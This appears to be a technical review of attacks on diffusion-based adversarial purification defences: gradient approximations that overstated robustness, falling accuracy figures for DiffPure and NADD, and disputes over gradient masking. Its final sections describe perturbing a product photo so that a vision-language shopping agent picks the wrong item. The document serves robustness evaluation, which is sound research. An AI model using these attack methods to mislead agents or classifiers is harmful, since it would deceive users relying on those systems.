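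$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\min_{x'} C(x',\xi)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C(x',\xi)\big].$$

The left side is robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the draws in advance, and the right side is robust accuracy against one who must choose an image first. The gap between them persists even when both attackers have perfect gradients, so it is not gradient masking in the usual sense, though an attack with poor gradients can make the gap look larger than it is.

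### Why approximate gradients overstated the result

To save memory, early evaluations approximated the gradient in ways that weakened the attack.

BPDA with the identity relies on the purifier's output resembling its input, but here the output is three times as far from the clean image as the attacked input was. Much of the attack's limited perturbation also points off the manifold, so the denoising steps remove it, as in the example of the projection toward a line.

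The original DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation backwards from the final state. A contracting flow expands when it runs backwards, so small numerical errors grow. If each of 100 steps multiplies a deviation by 0.9, reversing them all multiplies an error by about 38,000. The software limits this growth by storing the noise and taking small steps, but the gradient it returns is not exactly the defense's gradient.

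A surrogate chain denoises in fewer, longer steps, and the attacker differentiates through those. Its gradient can be wrong even when its output looks right. In the earlier two-attractor flow, starting at 0.05, a defense that takes 100 steps of 0.1 ends very near 1, with a derivative of about 0.000005. A surrogate that takes 10 steps of 1 ends at 0.93, which gives the same label, but its derivative is −4.2. PGD would follow this large gradient away from the decision boundary. Real surrogates for diffusion models are less crude, but they add noise in fewer steps than the defense does, so they cannot reproduce its random draws exactly even when the attacker knows them.

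Checkpointing, which recomputes the states during the backward pass, keeps the gradient exact but takes more time. Liu and Wei's full-gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 took ten days on one graphics processor.

### How the reported accuracy fell

The table follows DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last two rows let the attacker know the random draws.

| Year and source | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
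| 2022, original DiffPure paper | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| 2023, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | PGD with averaging | 46.84% |
| 2024, *ADBM* | PGD with averaging | 45.83% |
| 2025, Yiming Liu and colleagues | Fixed draws | 16.8% |
| 2025, Liu and Wei | PGD, fixed draws | 23.7% |

The first four figures come from Liu and Wei's review of the field. The evaluations used different test images and attack settings, and the last one used a different implementation of the diffusion model, so differences of a few points mean little. The first drop, of about 24 points, came from better attacks on the same defense under the same threat model, so the original figure was too high. The second drop, of more than 20 points, came from giving the attacker more knowledge.

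The choice of attack mattered even within one evaluation protocol. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists DiffPure results from earlier papers, with accuracy of 81.45% under BPDA with averaging, 63.06% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with averaging. Running only the first attack would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 34.6 percentage points.

Two further works extended the attacks. DiffAttack (2023) reduced the memory needed to compute gradients through the whole chain enough to make it practical. DiffBreak (2025) evaluated purifiers that take a majority vote over several purified copies of an image. An averaged attack is better matched to a majority vote than to a single draw, because it optimises for the average over draws and the vote is closer to that average.

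### The genuine share

Without a purifier, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier has almost no accuracy under attacks of size 8/255. Purification raises this to between 17% and 24% even when the attacker knows the random draws, so this part of the robustness does not depend on hiding them. The compression rate explains most of the variation between purifiers. These accuracies are upper bounds, because one of the attacks used 40 steps of PGD and a longer or better attack might lower them.

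Hiding the random draws from the attacker adds another 22 to 30 points, which brings the total to about 46%. Researchers disagree about whether to count these points. Liu and Wei call them gradient masking and leave them out of what they consider bona fide robustness. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) similarly accept a purifier as effective only if it withstands both averaged attacks and attacks in which the attacker knows the random draws. The argument for counting the points is that the conventional white-box threat model hides future random draws from the attacker, and the averaged attacks of 2023 and 2024 follow that model.

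The conventional view seems right if the defender draws new, unpredictable noise and the attacker has a single attempt, but either condition can fail. A defender who derives the random seed from the image, so that results are reproducible, lets the attacker work out the draws. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly does not need to know them. If an image fools the defense on 30% of draws, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 83%. An evaluator can report the success rates for both single and repeated attempts and say which one fits the deployment.

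The same split has been measured less reliably on ImageNet. The 29.5% figure with fixed draws comes from BPDA on 200 images, and exact gradients would probably lower it.

### What recent purifiers are tested with

Nguyen and colleagues tested their purifier, NADD, with PGD averaged over 20 draws, with AutoAttack, and with BPDA plus averaging, each on 512 images. NADD uses much more noise than DiffPure but at most 38 time steps, few enough to differentiate through all of them. To keep the image recognisable, it mixes the submitted image, plus a random offset, back into the state during the early denoising steps. Because the input enters at many steps, contraction alone cannot remove its influence. When the mixing continued to the last step, accuracy under attack was close to zero because the defense rebuilt the adversarial perturbation.

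The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with WideResNet-28-10 classifiers. The first row is an adversarially trained network without a purifier, and the third is the purifier proposed in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

| Defense | Clean | PGD with averaging | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.06% |
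| Eight purification runs in a row | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |

NADD beats adversarial training by almost eight points under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack was the weaker of the two attacks on all three purifiers and the stronger on the adversarially trained network. Equilibrium models showed the same pattern. If we take the lower figure in each row, NADD is about four points behind adversarial training, with better clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues' claimed ImageNet record, 44.23% at 4/255, is also an AutoAttack figure, so it may be too high by a similar margin. They conjecture that extra noise helps in "deceiving white-box attacks", but in these tests they did not hold the random draws fixed, which would have isolated that effect.

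Hoang and colleagues avoid the dispute by making the purifier deterministic. For each image, it searches the neighbourhood for a point that a denoiser reconstructs well from noisy copies. It uses the same stored noise every time, so an attacker does not need to average over random noise. But the search is an optimisation, so the attack has to keep the second-order terms. Hoang and colleagues describe the accuracy under such an attack as a reliable lower bound. That would be true only if the attack found the worst perturbation for every image, which no gradient attack guarantees.

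### Exact gradients and a very large limit

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful checks on attacks in this recent work, though for a different task. It puts purifiers in front of a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. The agent sees a web page with five products and has to pick the one requested. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product to make the agent pick it.

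The attack backpropagates exactly through every denoising step, with checkpointing, and averages over two random draws per iteration. Lin and colleagues tested two main purifiers at a limit of 64/255, where the perturbation is plainly visible. DC-4 is a four-step version of a published purifier that adds more noise in some regions of the page than in others. The second purifier adds the same amount of noise everywhere and denoises in two steps. On 60 pages, DC-4's accuracy was 87.5% against an attacker who did not know about the purifier and 57.5% against the attack through it. The two-step purifier's accuracy was 85.0% and 50.8%, respectively.

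They then checked on 20 pages whether the attack had converged, tripling the iterations to 180 and adding a restart. DC-4 lost 2.5 points, which is within the noise. The fixed-noise purifier fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so the 60-iteration attack on it had stopped too early, and its figure of 50.8% is probably too high.

The last check raised the limit on 10 pages.

| Limit | DC-4 | Fixed noise level |
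|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

The large drop at 128/255 means the gradient carries information. But tripling the limit from 8/255 to 24/255 made no clear difference, which is one symptom of an attack that makes little progress.

For an image classifier, 30% to 35% at this limit would be damning, because the attacker could turn every photo grey. In the shopping task, however, the attacker cannot change the photo of the requested product, so the right answer stays visible on the page. The attacker can turn the wrong photo into an even blend of itself and the requested product, but a sensible agent might still choose correctly. Random guessing would score 20%, but a perfect attack could push accuracy below that. With 10 pages, a result of 30% is also compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%.

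The residue therefore neither proves masking nor rules it out. Lin and colleagues rightly treat their figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds. Their data suggest a sharper version of the check. When they blanked the photo of the requested product, the agent's accuracy fell to 21.0% without a purifier and 19.5% with DC-4. If the attacker could also alter that photo by 128/255, a working attack should reduce accuracy at least about as much as blanking does, so any accuracy far above 20% would show that the attack had failed.
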